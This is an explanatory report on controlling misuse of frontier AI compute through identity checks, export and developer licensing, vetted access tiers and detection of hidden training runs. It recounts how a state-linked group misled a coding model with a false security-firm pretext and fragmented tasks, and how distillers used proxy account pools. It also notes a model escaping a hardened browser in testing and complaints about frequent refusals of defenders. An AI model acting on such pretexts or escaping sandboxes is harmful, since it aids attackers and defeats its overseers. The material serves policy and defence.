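# Know-your-customer rules, licensing and on-chip controls against misuse of frontier AI compute

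## What are these controls, and what misuse are they meant to stop?

Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time, take thousands of specialised chips to build and thousands more to serve to the public. Governments and companies have therefore begun to limit dangerous uses of AI by controlling compute, meaning computing power and the chips that supply it. The controls fall into four groups. Know-your-customer (KYC) checks establish the identity, owners and purpose of a customer who wants to use a model or rent chips, and detect later changes. Licensing rules require government permission to sell chips abroad or, in some proposals, to train a model. Location checks establish whether an exported chip is still where the buyer promised to keep it. Mechanisms inside the chip could limit what it does or produce evidence of what it has done, though many of these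 exist only as research designs.

### Training, running and measuring a model

A frontier model is a neural network, a very long list of numbers, called weights, that together turn an input (such as a question) into an output (such as an answer). Training adjusts the weights using vast amounts of data until the outputs are good. Running the model, or inference, means feeding new inputs through the finished weights. A developer can keep the file of finished weights and sell access over the internet (a hosted model) or publish the file (an open-weight model), after which anyone can download and run it.

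*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) estimates that training an advanced model takes tens of thousands of chips in a data centre, while running a single copy takes perhaps a few dozen. Running all the copies together takes far more, and the paper cites an estimate by Amazon's cloud business, now some years old, that inference made up 90% of its workload. Someone training a new frontier model therefore can't hide among ordinary users the way one person misusing a finished model can.

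The usual measure of a training run is its total FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). A US executive order of October 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, but a later order revoked it in January 2025.

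Export law needs a measure of the chip rather than of the model. The US uses total processing performance (TPP), which is the chip's peak operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. Chips process short, less precise numbers faster than long ones, and multiplying by bit length largely offsets this difference. A chip that performs 2,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers and 1,000 trillion on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 16,000 either way. US rules control chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025). The TPP of a group of chips is the sum of their individual values.

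A US rule of November 2026 on renting out chips sets its threshold at 12 million TPP. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), relaying TechCrunch, equates this with about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. That is roughly 16,000 TPP per chip. Running nonstop at full speed on 16-bit numbers, 750 such chips would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about five months and 10²⁶ in a little over four years. Real training runs fall short of peak speed, so training would take longer, and a developer in a hurry would need far more chips.

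### From the factory to the user

The designer of an AI chip, most often Nvidia, sends the design to a manufacturer, which for the most advanced chips has usually been the Taiwanese company TSMC. TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. A server maker mounts the finished chips in servers, commonly eight to a server, and data centre operators buy the servers by the hundred or the thousand. A few very large companies fill data centres for their own use. Most AI developers rent chips, either from the big cloud companies (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) or from neoclouds, newer firms that mainly rent out AI chips. The developer then trains a model on the chips and opens it to users.

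Somebody can ask questions, or refuse, at each handover. The factory can look into who owns the company whose chips it is making. The chip maker and the server maker can turn a buyer away, and a government can forbid them to ship. The data centre can refuse a tenant and, unlike anyone further up the chain, can also act after the deal is made. As Egan and Heim (2023) point out in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, a provider can cut off rented access at any stage, whereas nobody can call back an exported chip or control what its new owner does with it. The developer of a hosted model can close a user's account, but a developer that has published the weights can't cut off people who have downloaded them.

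The customer named on a contract may not be the party that matters, so KYC checks look for the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls the company. The November 2026 rule goes further. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes it as extending beyond the direct customer to the company for which that customer trains or provides models. One firm may also occupy several links in the chain. Google owns data centres, trains models and serves users, so a data centre's check on its tenant would be Google checking itself. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) recognise this problem in *Governing Through the Cloud* and want the same duties to cover internal use, but a company's reports about itself are weaker evidence than a supplier's reports about an unrelated customer.

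### Four kinds of misuse

"Misuse of compute" covers several problems that have little in common except the chips.

In the most familiar kind of misuse, a customer with an ordinary account asks a hosted model for help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. No chips change hands, and the request uses too little compute for FLOP counts to reveal it. The company that operates the model is the one that can notice, because the requests pass through its systems.

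Someone can avoid an AI company's monitoring of its hosted models by renting chips and using them to train or run a dangerous model. Training a frontier model from scratch uses thousands of chips for months, which a cloud provider can see in its billing records. Running a downloaded or stolen model may take only a few dozen chips and look like any small firm's workload. Egan and Heim wrote in 2023 that US cloud providers had no obligation to verify customers' identities before giving them access to advanced AI compute.

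Export law mainly addresses diversion, in which chips lawfully shipped to one buyer end up with another whom the law bars. The feared misuser in these cases is usually a state. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justified its limits on sales to China by citing the role of advanced chips in weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and high-tech surveillance. It also argued that AI models trained on such chips can improve the design and use of all of these. A barred buyer can also gain access to chips without smuggling by renting them in a third country. BIS had earlier advised that selling computing capacity fell outside its rules because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) contrasts that position with the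 rule of November 2026.

The last kind of misuse is a large training run hidden from regulators. The operator may be a well-known company or a government that owns its chips legally but trains something it has agreed, or is legally required, not to train. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) explains that such a run is hard to spot even for an inspector who knows exactly where the data centre is, because training a model for crime takes the same hardware as training a beneficial one and differs at most in code and data. Identity checks don't help much, since the operator's identity is already known.

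### Three permissions that share a name

People who argue about "licensing AI" often mean different things by it.

An export licence is government permission to ship controlled goods abroad, transfer them there, or put them to a controlled use. The US Bureau of Industry and Security grants or refuses licences for particular transactions. In January 2026, it moved applications to export certain chips to China from presumed refusal to case-by-case review. Its notice in the Federal Register (2026) covers chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below a set limit, and names the H200 as an example. One condition is that the recipient run its own know-your-customer checks to keep barred parties from using the chips remotely.

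A developer licence would be government permission to train or release a model. It would apply to the company and its model, wherever the chips came from. Heim and colleagues describe how cloud providers could help enforce licensing by refusing to supply compute to unlicensed developers or to run unlicensed models.

A chip operating licence is a digitally signed permission that a chip checks before it runs at full speed. Some papers call the idea "offline licensing". In one design that Ansari reviews, the licence gives the chip a usage allowance that shrinks as the chip computes. He says this kind of on-chip metering still needs research and development.

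A Malaysian company that runs a data centre could encounter all three kinds of licence. Under the November 2026 rule, its supplier needs an export licence to send it advanced American chips. If a start-up then rented those chips to train a frontier model, a government that had adopted developer licensing would require the start-up to have a licence. If the chips required a new signed permission every few months, the data centre would need chip operating licences for years after the shipment cleared customs.

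The controls also face different objections. Sastry and colleagues report the worry that licences for large-scale AI development would shut out competitors and let incumbents capture the regulator. They also report the worry that export controls push China to build its own chip industry faster. Either worry could be right without the other, and neither has much to do with a technical question about on-chip controls, which is whether a chip can check a digital signature securely.

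### Why start with the chips?

Developers need data, algorithms and skilled people as well as compute, so a policy that targets compute needs a justification. Sastry and colleagues, nineteen researchers from OpenAI, Oxford, Cambridge and elsewhere, give the fullest one. They first observe that more compute has reliably led to more capable models. The compute used for notable models doubled about every six months after 2010, while the computing power that a dollar buys doubled only about every two years. Larger clusters and budgets made up the difference. They then give four reasons why a government could control compute more easily than the other inputs.

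Large amounts of compute are detectable. A cluster of 20,000 H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling and networking, and the building needs permits and a grid connection. But most large data centres hold general-purpose hardware, an owner could put one underground, and satellite images don't show what the machines are computing.

Compute is also excludable, meaning its holder can keep others from using it. While one customer uses a chip's capacity, no one else can use that capacity. Published algorithms and data, by contrast, can be copied for free, leaving the original intact. Sastry and colleagues recall that the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s.

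Chips have known speeds and cloud companies bill by the hour, so a provider can estimate how much compute a customer has used, in total FLOP, without reading any of the customer's data. The total is a less certain guide to danger, because better algorithms get the same capability from fewer operations, which makes any fixed threshold outdated over time. Ansari adds that the EU, US and UK have all relied on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical means of checking them.

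Few firms make advanced AI chips. Around 2020 TSMC had about 90% of the contract manufacturing market for the most advanced chips, and by 2023 Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre graphics processors, the standard AI chip. These figures are old, and the shares may not last. Of the four properties, this concentration is the most exposed to politics, because export controls give the countries they target a reason to build their own supply chains.

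Sastry and colleagues expect rules on how AI is used as well as controls on chips, but doubt that punishing harmful use, as the law does with most products, would be enough by itself. A finished model can run on so little hardware that regulators would miss many copies, particularly stolen ones. Some harms also spread far beyond the place where the model runs. For example, a single leak of a pathogen design could be enough to cause harm elsewhere.

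That reply also reveals a weakness in compute controls. If copies are so hard to find, control over compute is strong before a dangerous model exists and much weaker afterwards. The case for these controls is good for very large training runs, fair for services that reach millions of users, and poor for small or copied models run on modest hardware. Egan and Heim concede that some less advanced models already raise concerns about biochemical weapons without needing massive compute, and they leave those to other safeguards.

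### Where the ideas came from

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules come from banking. US law requires banks to identify customers and their beneficial owners, check risky ones more closely, monitor accounts and report suspicious activity. Egan and Heim recount that regulators did not enforce the reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied until a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston that year led to a sharp rise in reports. Customers also split their transactions to stay under the $10,000 reporting threshold. Microsoft suggested KYC for AI, and Egan and Heim later worked out a scheme for cloud companies that rent out very large amounts of compute.

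The idea of monitoring the chips themselves comes more from arms control. Shavit modeled his proposal on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, under which inspectors verify that states enrich uranium for power stations and not for bombs, although the same centrifuges can do both. He proposed that chips keep occasional traces of the training they perform, which inspectors would later compare with the developer's records. He acknowledged that buyers already held hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features, and that his system would not cover small-scale training or stop anyone from copying a finished model's weights.

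The controls line up with the chain and the four kinds of misuse as follows.

| Control | Link in the chain | Misuse it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| KYC checks on model users | Model developer to user | Harmful use of a hosted model |
| KYC checks on renters of chips | Data centre to model developer | Training or running a dangerous model on rented chips; remote use by barred companies |
| Export licence | Chip or server maker to data centre; since November 2026 also some renting by data centres abroad | Diversion of chips to barred buyers; remote use by barred companies |
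| Developer licence | Government to model developer | Training or releasing a dangerous model, on rented or owned chips |
| Location verification | Chips in the data centre, after the sale | Diversion of chips to barred buyers |
| Chip operating licence | Chips in the data centre, for as long as they run | Use of diverted chips; large training runs without permission |
| On-chip records and signed statements about what a chip ran | Chips in the data centre, with inspectors | Large training runs hidden from regulators |

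## How can an AI company know who is using its models?

The company that hosts a model receives every request through an account, but the user may have opened that account under a false name, bought it or stolen it. Stricter checks give better evidence of who the user is, but they cost money and put off honest customers. The American developers OpenAI and Anthropic therefore keep their strictest checks for people who want the most dangerous capabilities, and require little more than a login from most other users.

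### Logins, payments and account history

To open an account, a customer typically gives an email address or phone number and, for a paid plan, a payment card. A login shows that somebody has the password, and a payment shows that somebody can use the card. The bank that issued the card has probably identified its holder, since banks have KYC duties, but the AI company doesn't see the bank's file. The card may also be prepaid, borrowed or stolen. Neither the login nor the payment shows how many people share the account. A user's network address suggests a country, but the user can route traffic through a server somewhere else.

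Even without knowing a user's name, a company can use an account to link requests over time and respond to signs of risk. A month of questions about flaws in other people's systems may be much stronger evidence of misuse than one question about a software flaw. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes one use of this kind of evidence. The model GPT-6 Astra refuses a wider range of cyber requests from accounts that OpenAI rates as higher risk, and the company has also given its monitoring systems more context for these users.

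Banned users can escape their risk rating by opening a new account with a clean history, so risk ratings work best when new accounts are expensive or slow to get. Requiring payment helps a little, and both companies require it of individuals who want special access for cybersecurity work.

### Documents and faces

In an identity check, the customer photographs a passport or similar document and often takes a selfie, which the checker compares with the portrait on the document. Anthropic may require a live selfie, taken with a phone during the check, so that someone with a stolen passport can't simply upload a picture of its owner.

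Anthropic verifies users' identity for "a few use cases", including access to certain capabilities and routine account checks, according to its *Identity verification on Claude*. An outside company, Persona Identities, collects and holds the images users submit. In April 2026, TechRadar reported that some users were worried about what would happen to their data. OpenAI also asks for identification only occasionally, according to its *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?*. Both companies require the physical document and reject photocopies, screenshots and digital IDs, which are easier to forge or share.

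If an identity check works, the company learns that the person on camera at that moment had a face matching a genuine document. It doesn't learn who will use the account the next day, or who is paying the person to open it. Someone recruited to open an account and sell it passes the check with their own face and passport.

OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* allows each individual to verify only one account or organisation, and warns that further attempts may lead to blocked access. (An API, or application programming interface, lets a customer's own software send requests to a model.) Someone who wants a hundred verified accounts therefore needs a hundred people, whereas an email check would require only a hundred addresses.

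Honest people also fail these checks, because of a blurry photo or an expired licence, and the two companies treat them differently. When users run out of attempts, Anthropic invites them to contact its staff. OpenAI doesn't allow manual overrides and won't explain individual decisions, though its notice may offer a retry or an appeal. Rejected customers keep the access they already had. OpenAI's approach makes it harder for an impostor to persuade a support agent to approve them, but it also gives wrongly rejected people less recourse.

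### Organisations

Businesses send most of their requests through the API, where the customer is a company and the "user" may be a program. To verify a business, OpenAI can ask for its legal name, address, tax or registration number and official documents, along with evidence that the applicant is authorized to act for it. OpenAI may compare this information with public registers and run what it calls compliance or risk screening. Anthropic asks for the business's legal name, address and registration number, plus the applicant's own photo ID.

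These checks can establish that a company exists and that a real person applied in its name, but not that the company does what it claims, because anyone can register a shell company and get genuine papers for it. They also don't show which employee is using the model. When OpenAI introduced its check in April 2025, the analyst Avivah Litan told IT Brew (2025) that it verified organisations, not individual users.

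A customer's ownership is even harder to establish. Since September 2025 Anthropic's terms have barred companies that are more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in regions it doesn't serve, such as China. The rule applies wherever the subsidiary operates, so a Singapore company with a Chinese parent is barred even though Singapore is a supported country. To enforce the rule, Anthropic has to know the customer's beneficial owner. Yet its public list of what an organisation must provide doesn't include the owners' names, and neither does OpenAI's. Both companies may look owners up elsewhere, but public registers in many countries record only the immediate shareholder, so a chain of holding companies can hide the ultimate owner.

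Another gap arises when a firm builds a chatbot on a hosted model. The firm passes its users' questions to the model's developer, which may be able to identify only the firm. According to IT Brew, OpenAI's safety guidance encourages businesses to know their own customers. This leaves the check to thousands of firms with less money and expertise than OpenAI, some of which earn more if they don't check carefully.

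### How abusers have got through

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state, which it calls GTG-1002, had used Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code in an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations. A few of the intrusions succeeded. The operators told the model they worked for a legitimate security firm and were testing defences. They also broke the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Anthropic noticed the pattern of activity and closed the accounts.

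An identity check would have made the campaign harder but probably wouldn't have prevented it. A state intelligence service can supply real people with real passports, and can register a security firm if it needs one. The group's behaviour gave it away. It had convinced the model that it was doing authorised testing. Anthropic could have investigated that claim by asking for evidence of the employer and the contract, and vetted-access programmes now ask for similar information.

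Another kind of abuse is "illicit distillation", Anthropic's term for training another model on Claude's outputs (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). The copier gets some of the capability that took Anthropic so much compute to produce, without stealing the weights. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers of doing this through thousands of fraudulent accounts. Much of the access came from proxy services, which hold large pools of accounts and resell access to them. When Anthropic closes one account, the proxy moves the traffic to another, and it can mix the copier's requests with those of ordinary customers.

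Each request in a distillation campaign may be harmless, such as a maths problem, so a company has to detect the campaign from the volume of requests and the similarities between supposedly unrelated accounts. Identity checks should help more here than against GTG-1002, because distillation campaigns depend on large numbers of cheap accounts.

People also steal access from honest customers. A program that uses the API identifies itself with a key, a long string of characters that works much like a password, and developers sometimes accidentally publish their keys with their code. Whoever finds a key can use it or sell it. The requests are then attributed and billed to a company that has passed every check, so stricter checks at sign-up don't prevent this kind of theft.

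### Vetted access to dangerous capabilities

Under vetted access, a company asks about a customer's purpose and security as well as their identity. This approach is most developed in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders need much the same skills. For example, someone who wants to repair a flaw in a program often has to show first that an attacker could exploit it.

OpenAI started its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026 with automated identity checks. It soon added higher tiers for people willing to prove that they defend systems for a living, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports. In August it divided the programme into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. OpenAI describes the arrangement at the end of November 2026 roughly as follows, where "reduced refusals" means that the model helps with sensitive but authorised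 work it would otherwise decline.

| | No approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | – | Individuals, businesses, governments | Organisations only |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the user's organisation also has Red approval | Reduced refusals |
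| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Only with a separate approval |

The row for GPT-6 Astra reflects what OpenAI found before releasing it. Astra was the first model OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, which means that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. In one test, a hardened browser opened a single file, and Astra broke out of the browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. OpenAI released the model widely in September but, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported, kept the most advanced cyber functions for a small group of testers. Daybreak Blue members were to get access next,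 but in mid-November they were still waiting, and OpenAI was advising them to use GPT-6 Sol or Luna for sensitive work.

Applicants tell OpenAI about their organisation, the work they plan to do and the account they will use. OpenAI weighs identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. Individuals must complete an identity check. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that this check includes a government ID. Individuals must also sign in with a physical security key, a small device holding a secret that nobody can copy off it. The key must send OpenAI signed information about its device model, which rules out passkeys saved on a phone or in a password manager. For GPT-6 Cyber, the organisation must also send its requests from approved network addresses.

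The security key protects against account theft, which the earlier checks do not prevent, because a stolen password doesn't work without the device. An owner who wants to rent out the account can still plug in the key and pass along other people's requests. To stop this, OpenAI relies on monitoring and on its terms, which forbid resale. Monitoring requires records. In July 2026 Anthropic required members of its Cyber Verification Program to let it retain their data, and customers with a no-retention agreement needed a separate workspace.

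Vetting can also break down on the company's side. OpenAI disclosed that a technical fault had affected its verification process for individual Daybreak Blue accounts. It removed access from the affected members, apologised and told them to apply again. It didn't say what the fault had let through, if anything.

Anthropic ties vetting even more directly to safeguards by releasing one model under two names. It first did this in June 2026, with Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. It did the same with version 5.1 in September. Liu's *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1* describes the two 5.1 models as identical except for more permissive safeguards for vetted users. The same is true of version 5.2, which Anthropic announced in November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*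 (2026).

Classifiers (separate programs that sort requests by risk) check each request to Fable for high-risk cybersecurity work and most kinds of biology research. If they detect either, an older and weaker Claude model answers instead. Organisations with beneficial uses in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has offered three levels of access since October, all on paid plans.

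An approved Mythos user and an anonymous Fable user send their requests to the same weights. If the classifiers miss a dangerous request, the anonymous user gets the full capability without being vetted. OpenAI uses this method for Astra, but it also trains separate models for cybersecurity and gives unapproved users no access to them. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, relaying CyberScoop, quotes OpenAI as claiming that GPT-6 Cyber beats Astra on most cyber tasks even when Astra doesn't refuse. If that is right, a person who tricks Astra still gets less capability than a vetted customer. However, a separate model costs more to build and maintain, and Astra without restraints is already at the Critical level.

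### Does restricting access make screening easier?

The usual case for tiers is that a company can't examine everybody closely, so it should examine the few who ask for something dangerous. To test this with invented numbers, suppose a service has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 100 belong to malicious users. A screen catches 95% of the malicious accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. Now suppose the company instead puts its dangerous functions in a restricted tier, and 2,000 people apply, including the same 100 malicious users.

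| | All accounts | Applicants only |
|---|---|---|
| People screened | 1,000,000 | 2,000 |
| Malicious users flagged | 95 | 95 |
| Honest users flagged | 9,999 | 19 |
| Total flags | 10,094 | 114 |
| Share of flags that are right | 0.9% | 83% |

The screen is equally accurate in both columns, but malicious users are much rarer among all accounts than among applicants. The screen flags 95% of malicious users and 1% of honest ones, so a flag multiplies the odds that a user is malicious by 95. Among all accounts, those odds start at 1 to 9,999 and rise to about 1 to 105. Among applicants, they start at 1 to 19 and rise to 5 to 1.

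At half an hour per flag, reviewing the flags in the first column would take staff about 5,000 hours, nearly all of it spent on innocent people. The second column would take 57 hours. With 5,000 hours, the company could skip the automatic screen and have staff spend two and a half hours on each of the 2,000 applicants. Mistakes would also do less damage, because a wrongly rejected applicant would lose only the restricted functions, rather than the whole service as a wrongly banned user would.

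This supports tiers, but the example makes two generous assumptions. The first is that all the malicious users apply. Suppose only five of them do, and the other 1,995 applicants are honest. The screen then produces about 25 flags, of which under a fifth are correct. The tier has not failed, because the other 95 malicious users remain outside it. But they can still use the ordinary service, so preventing them from misusing it depends on that service's safeguards.

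Most evidence on that point comes from the companies. In OpenAI's tests with cyber jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into helping, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers and monitoring should catch some of the rest. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that over 1,000 hours of testing produced no universal jailbreak, a single trick that works on nearly any forbidden request. Narrower tricks may exist, and an attacker who has found one has no reason to apply for vetted access.

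The other assumption is that the screen works as well on a determined impostor as on a careless one. If half of the 100 malicious applicants have genuine front companies and pass, the screen flags the other 50 along with 19 honest people, so about 72% of its flags are still right. A company that looked only at its flags would think the screen was working well while 50 malicious users had access to its most dangerous model. To find them, the company has to keep monitoring users after approving them.

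Repeated attempts cause a similar problem. A malicious applicant with a 5% chance of passing each time has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 14 independent tries. OpenAI's rule of one verification per person is therefore more useful than it looks, because it stops a single person from trying again under another company's name.

### Does vetting favour large institutions?

OpenAI's Daybreak Red doesn't accept applications from individuals, so an independent researcher who looks for flaws in free software can't apply alone, even though they may do more for public security than a big bank does. The researcher may also lack the bank's registration number, security department and account manager at OpenAI. OpenAI's criteria include the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity as a whole, and a company with millions of customers can easily make that case. Daybreak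 also isn't available in every region.

Defenders without special access notice the difference in their work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were getting frequent refusals from frontier models. According to The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, some researchers complain that even the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. In June, when about 200 organisations had access to Anthropic's restricted model, Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks argued to Help Net Security that a capability limited to so few "barely moves the needle" for the industry.

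An AI company can let customers benefit from a restricted model without giving them direct access to it. For example, Anthropic's Claude Security uses Mythos to scan customers' code for flaws, and business customers on the Enterprise plan can use the product without joining the verification programme. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) also announced a $35 million fund for securing open-source software. OpenAI lets approved partners, such as the consultancy Accenture, build its restricted models into security services for their own clients.

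These measures should reach many organisations that would never pass the vetting themselves, or never attempt it. They help independent researchers less, because an Enterprise plan is a product for companies and SecurityWeek reported that the fund would begin with a small number of larger grants. Partner services also bring back the problem of customers' customers, since OpenAI depends on the partner to know who is using the service.

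A second reply is that better classifiers reduce the need for special access. In early testing, Anthropic counted about 55% fewer blocked requests with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, and about 60% fewer in cybersecurity, and said the safeguards were as robust as before. If that claim holds up outside the company, the change helps everyone, including people who can't or won't show a passport. But better classifiers can't remove the need for special access entirely, because someone planning an attack and someone running a routine test may ask for a working exploit in identical words.

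The restrictions may also be temporary. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, suggests that companies could open up a capability once society has adapted enough that it is no longer dangerous. This is plausible for software flaws, since attackers can't use a flaw that defenders have repaired. But each new model finds more flaws, so companies may always restrict the newest capability, even as they open up the previous year's.

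Individuals can get access through Daybreak Blue, so a company can vet a person who has no institution behind them. It could ask for past reports of flaws, references from software maintainers or a record of responsible disclosure. A human would have to read all that, but the example above allowed two and a half hours for each applicant. If real numbers are similar, the time needed for review is a weak reason to keep individuals out of the highest tier. A better reason is that an organisation can restrict access to its own network, supervise its staff and pay damages. An independent researcher under contract to a software foundation could meet some of those conditions through the foundation.

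## How can a cloud provider know who is renting its chips?

Someone who trains a model on rented chips doesn't need an account with OpenAI or Anthropic, so those companies don't vet them. The cloud provider has to do it instead. It can't read its customers' prompts, and it usually promises not to look at their data. But it has far fewer customers to check, because very few firms rent enough chips to train a frontier model. Most proposals for checking these firms copy the rules for banks.

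### What a bank does

Suppose a company called Birch Trading asks a bank for an account. The bank identifies the company by asking for its name, address and registration number, and verifies the answers against documents and public registers. It then looks for the beneficial owners. The US definition that Egan and Heim cite covers anyone who has substantial control over the company or owns at least 25% of it, directly or indirectly. If a Ms Alder owns 60% of a holding company that owns half of Birch, her share is 30%, so she is a beneficial owner. If five cousins owned 20% each, none of them would reach the 25% threshold, which is one reason the definition also includes control.

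Next, the bank rates the customer's risk. A local bakery gets routine treatment, while a firm with unexplained funding gets closer scrutiny, which can include a commissioned intelligence report on its owners. Once the account is open, the bank monitors it for payments that don't fit the stated business. In the US, it reports suspicious activity to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury agency that also conducts investigations and enforces the rules.

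All this is expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that in 2022 financial firms spent $40.7 billion in the US and $274.1 billion worldwide on complying with financial-crime rules.

### The same steps for compute

Egan and Heim would avoid most of that cost by checking only customers whose total compute passes a threshold. Their paper suggested starting at the level used to train GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million to train. Two months later, in comments to BIS titled *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, Heim and Egan (2023) supported the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold that President Biden had just set. They calculated that reaching it in 60 days would take about 48,000 H100 chips running at 40% of full speed. At $5 per chip-hour, that would cost about $350 million.

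A customer planning a run of that size would give the provider proof of incorporation and a list of its directors. It would add the date of birth, nationality, home address and government ID number of each beneficial owner and key member of staff. It would also say what the compute was for and whether it planned to sublet any. The provider would check these answers against domestic and foreign registers.

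To rate the risk, the provider would look for warning signs that the government had defined. Egan and Heim's suggestions include:

- a place on a US sanctions list or on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive controlled US goods
- owners or directors with strong ties to a country of concern
- funding from an unclear source
- large flows of data to or from a country of concern
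- a request for far more compute than today's leading models need.

The provider would monitor use mostly by adding up the chip-hours on the customer's bills. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold. For the customer with 48,000 chips, the warnings would come on days 30 and 48. If it reached the threshold on day 60 before passing the checks, it would lose access.

The count is less exact than it looks. A bill shows how long the customer had the chips but not how heavily they were used. At full speed, the same 48,000 chips would reach 10²⁶ FLOP on day 24, so a provider that assumed full speed would act more than a month early. Chips have activity counters, which give a better estimate where the provider can read them. Even then, the count includes experiments and abandoned attempts. Egan and Heim estimate that a developer's total use could be two to four times what the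 final training run takes.

Providers would report high-risk customers to a new unit in the Commerce Department. The government could order a provider to pause or stop serving a customer and could fine providers that deliberately broke the rules. Egan and Heim also suggest spot checks on customers and rewards for employees who report violations. They want these measures partly because a new regulator would know much less about data centres than the companies it regulated.

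### Four roles for a provider

Egan and Heim, with six other researchers, later made identity checks part of a wider scheme that gives compute providers four roles: securer, record keeper, verifier and enforcer.

As a securer, the provider protects its buildings, machines and network so that nobody steals a customer's model weights. In 2024 Heim and colleagues judged that good ordinary security would stop most opportunistic thieves but almost certainly not a state-backed hacking group. Security matters alongside customer checks because a thief who copies a frontier model's weights doesn't need to rent 48,000 chips to train one.

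A cloud provider can act as a record keeper, storing information about who rented which chips and when. After an accident or an attack, investigators can use these records to find out who was responsible. The provider can also act as a verifier, checking what customers say about their identity, the kind of work they are running and how much compute it uses. For example, if a customer claims to have trained several small models and no large one, the provider can compare that claim with its own data. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers keep most of this data to themselves and report a customer only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation.

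An enforcer refuses or withdraws service, as providers already do when customers break their terms. Blocking one forbidden model while leaving the customer's other work alone is much harder, because the provider would have to look at the customer's code or data to recognise the model.

### What can a provider see without reading the data?

A provider collects a good deal of information simply by running a data centre. The table combines the indicators from Heim and colleagues with those from Heim and Egan.

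| What the provider sees | What it suggests | How a customer could disguise it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips and how they are connected | Thousands of chips on very fast links suggest large-scale training | Split the order between providers |
| Chip-hours | The most compute the customer can have used | Split the order between providers |
| Network traffic | Training: heavy, regular traffic among the chips and little to the outside. Inference: steady traffic to many outside addresses, often with a dip at night | Change how the chips communicate, at some cost in speed |
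| Power draw | Training: high, synchronised peaks. Inference: more slack | Mix in other work or slow the chips down |
| Activity of each chip | The kind of calculation and how hard the chip is working | Use less efficient methods |

Training and inference can differ greatly in power draw. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a study of cloud data centres in which training left about 3% of the power capacity spare, compared with about 21% for inference.

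Researchers have trained classifiers to recognise AI work from such signals. Heim and colleagues reported in 2024 that one had reached 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. They doubted that it would do as well in a commercial data centre, because researchers had mostly generated the test data by running standard jobs themselves. The researchers also hadn't tried to disguise those jobs. In April 2026, Ansari wrote that nobody had yet systematically tested these classifiers against deliberate evasion.

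In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded 1,404 runs of training, inference and other work on nine models of Nvidia chip. They took nine readings once a second, all of which the chips already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use. Their classifier distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy, and it wrongly labelled about 3% of the other work as training.

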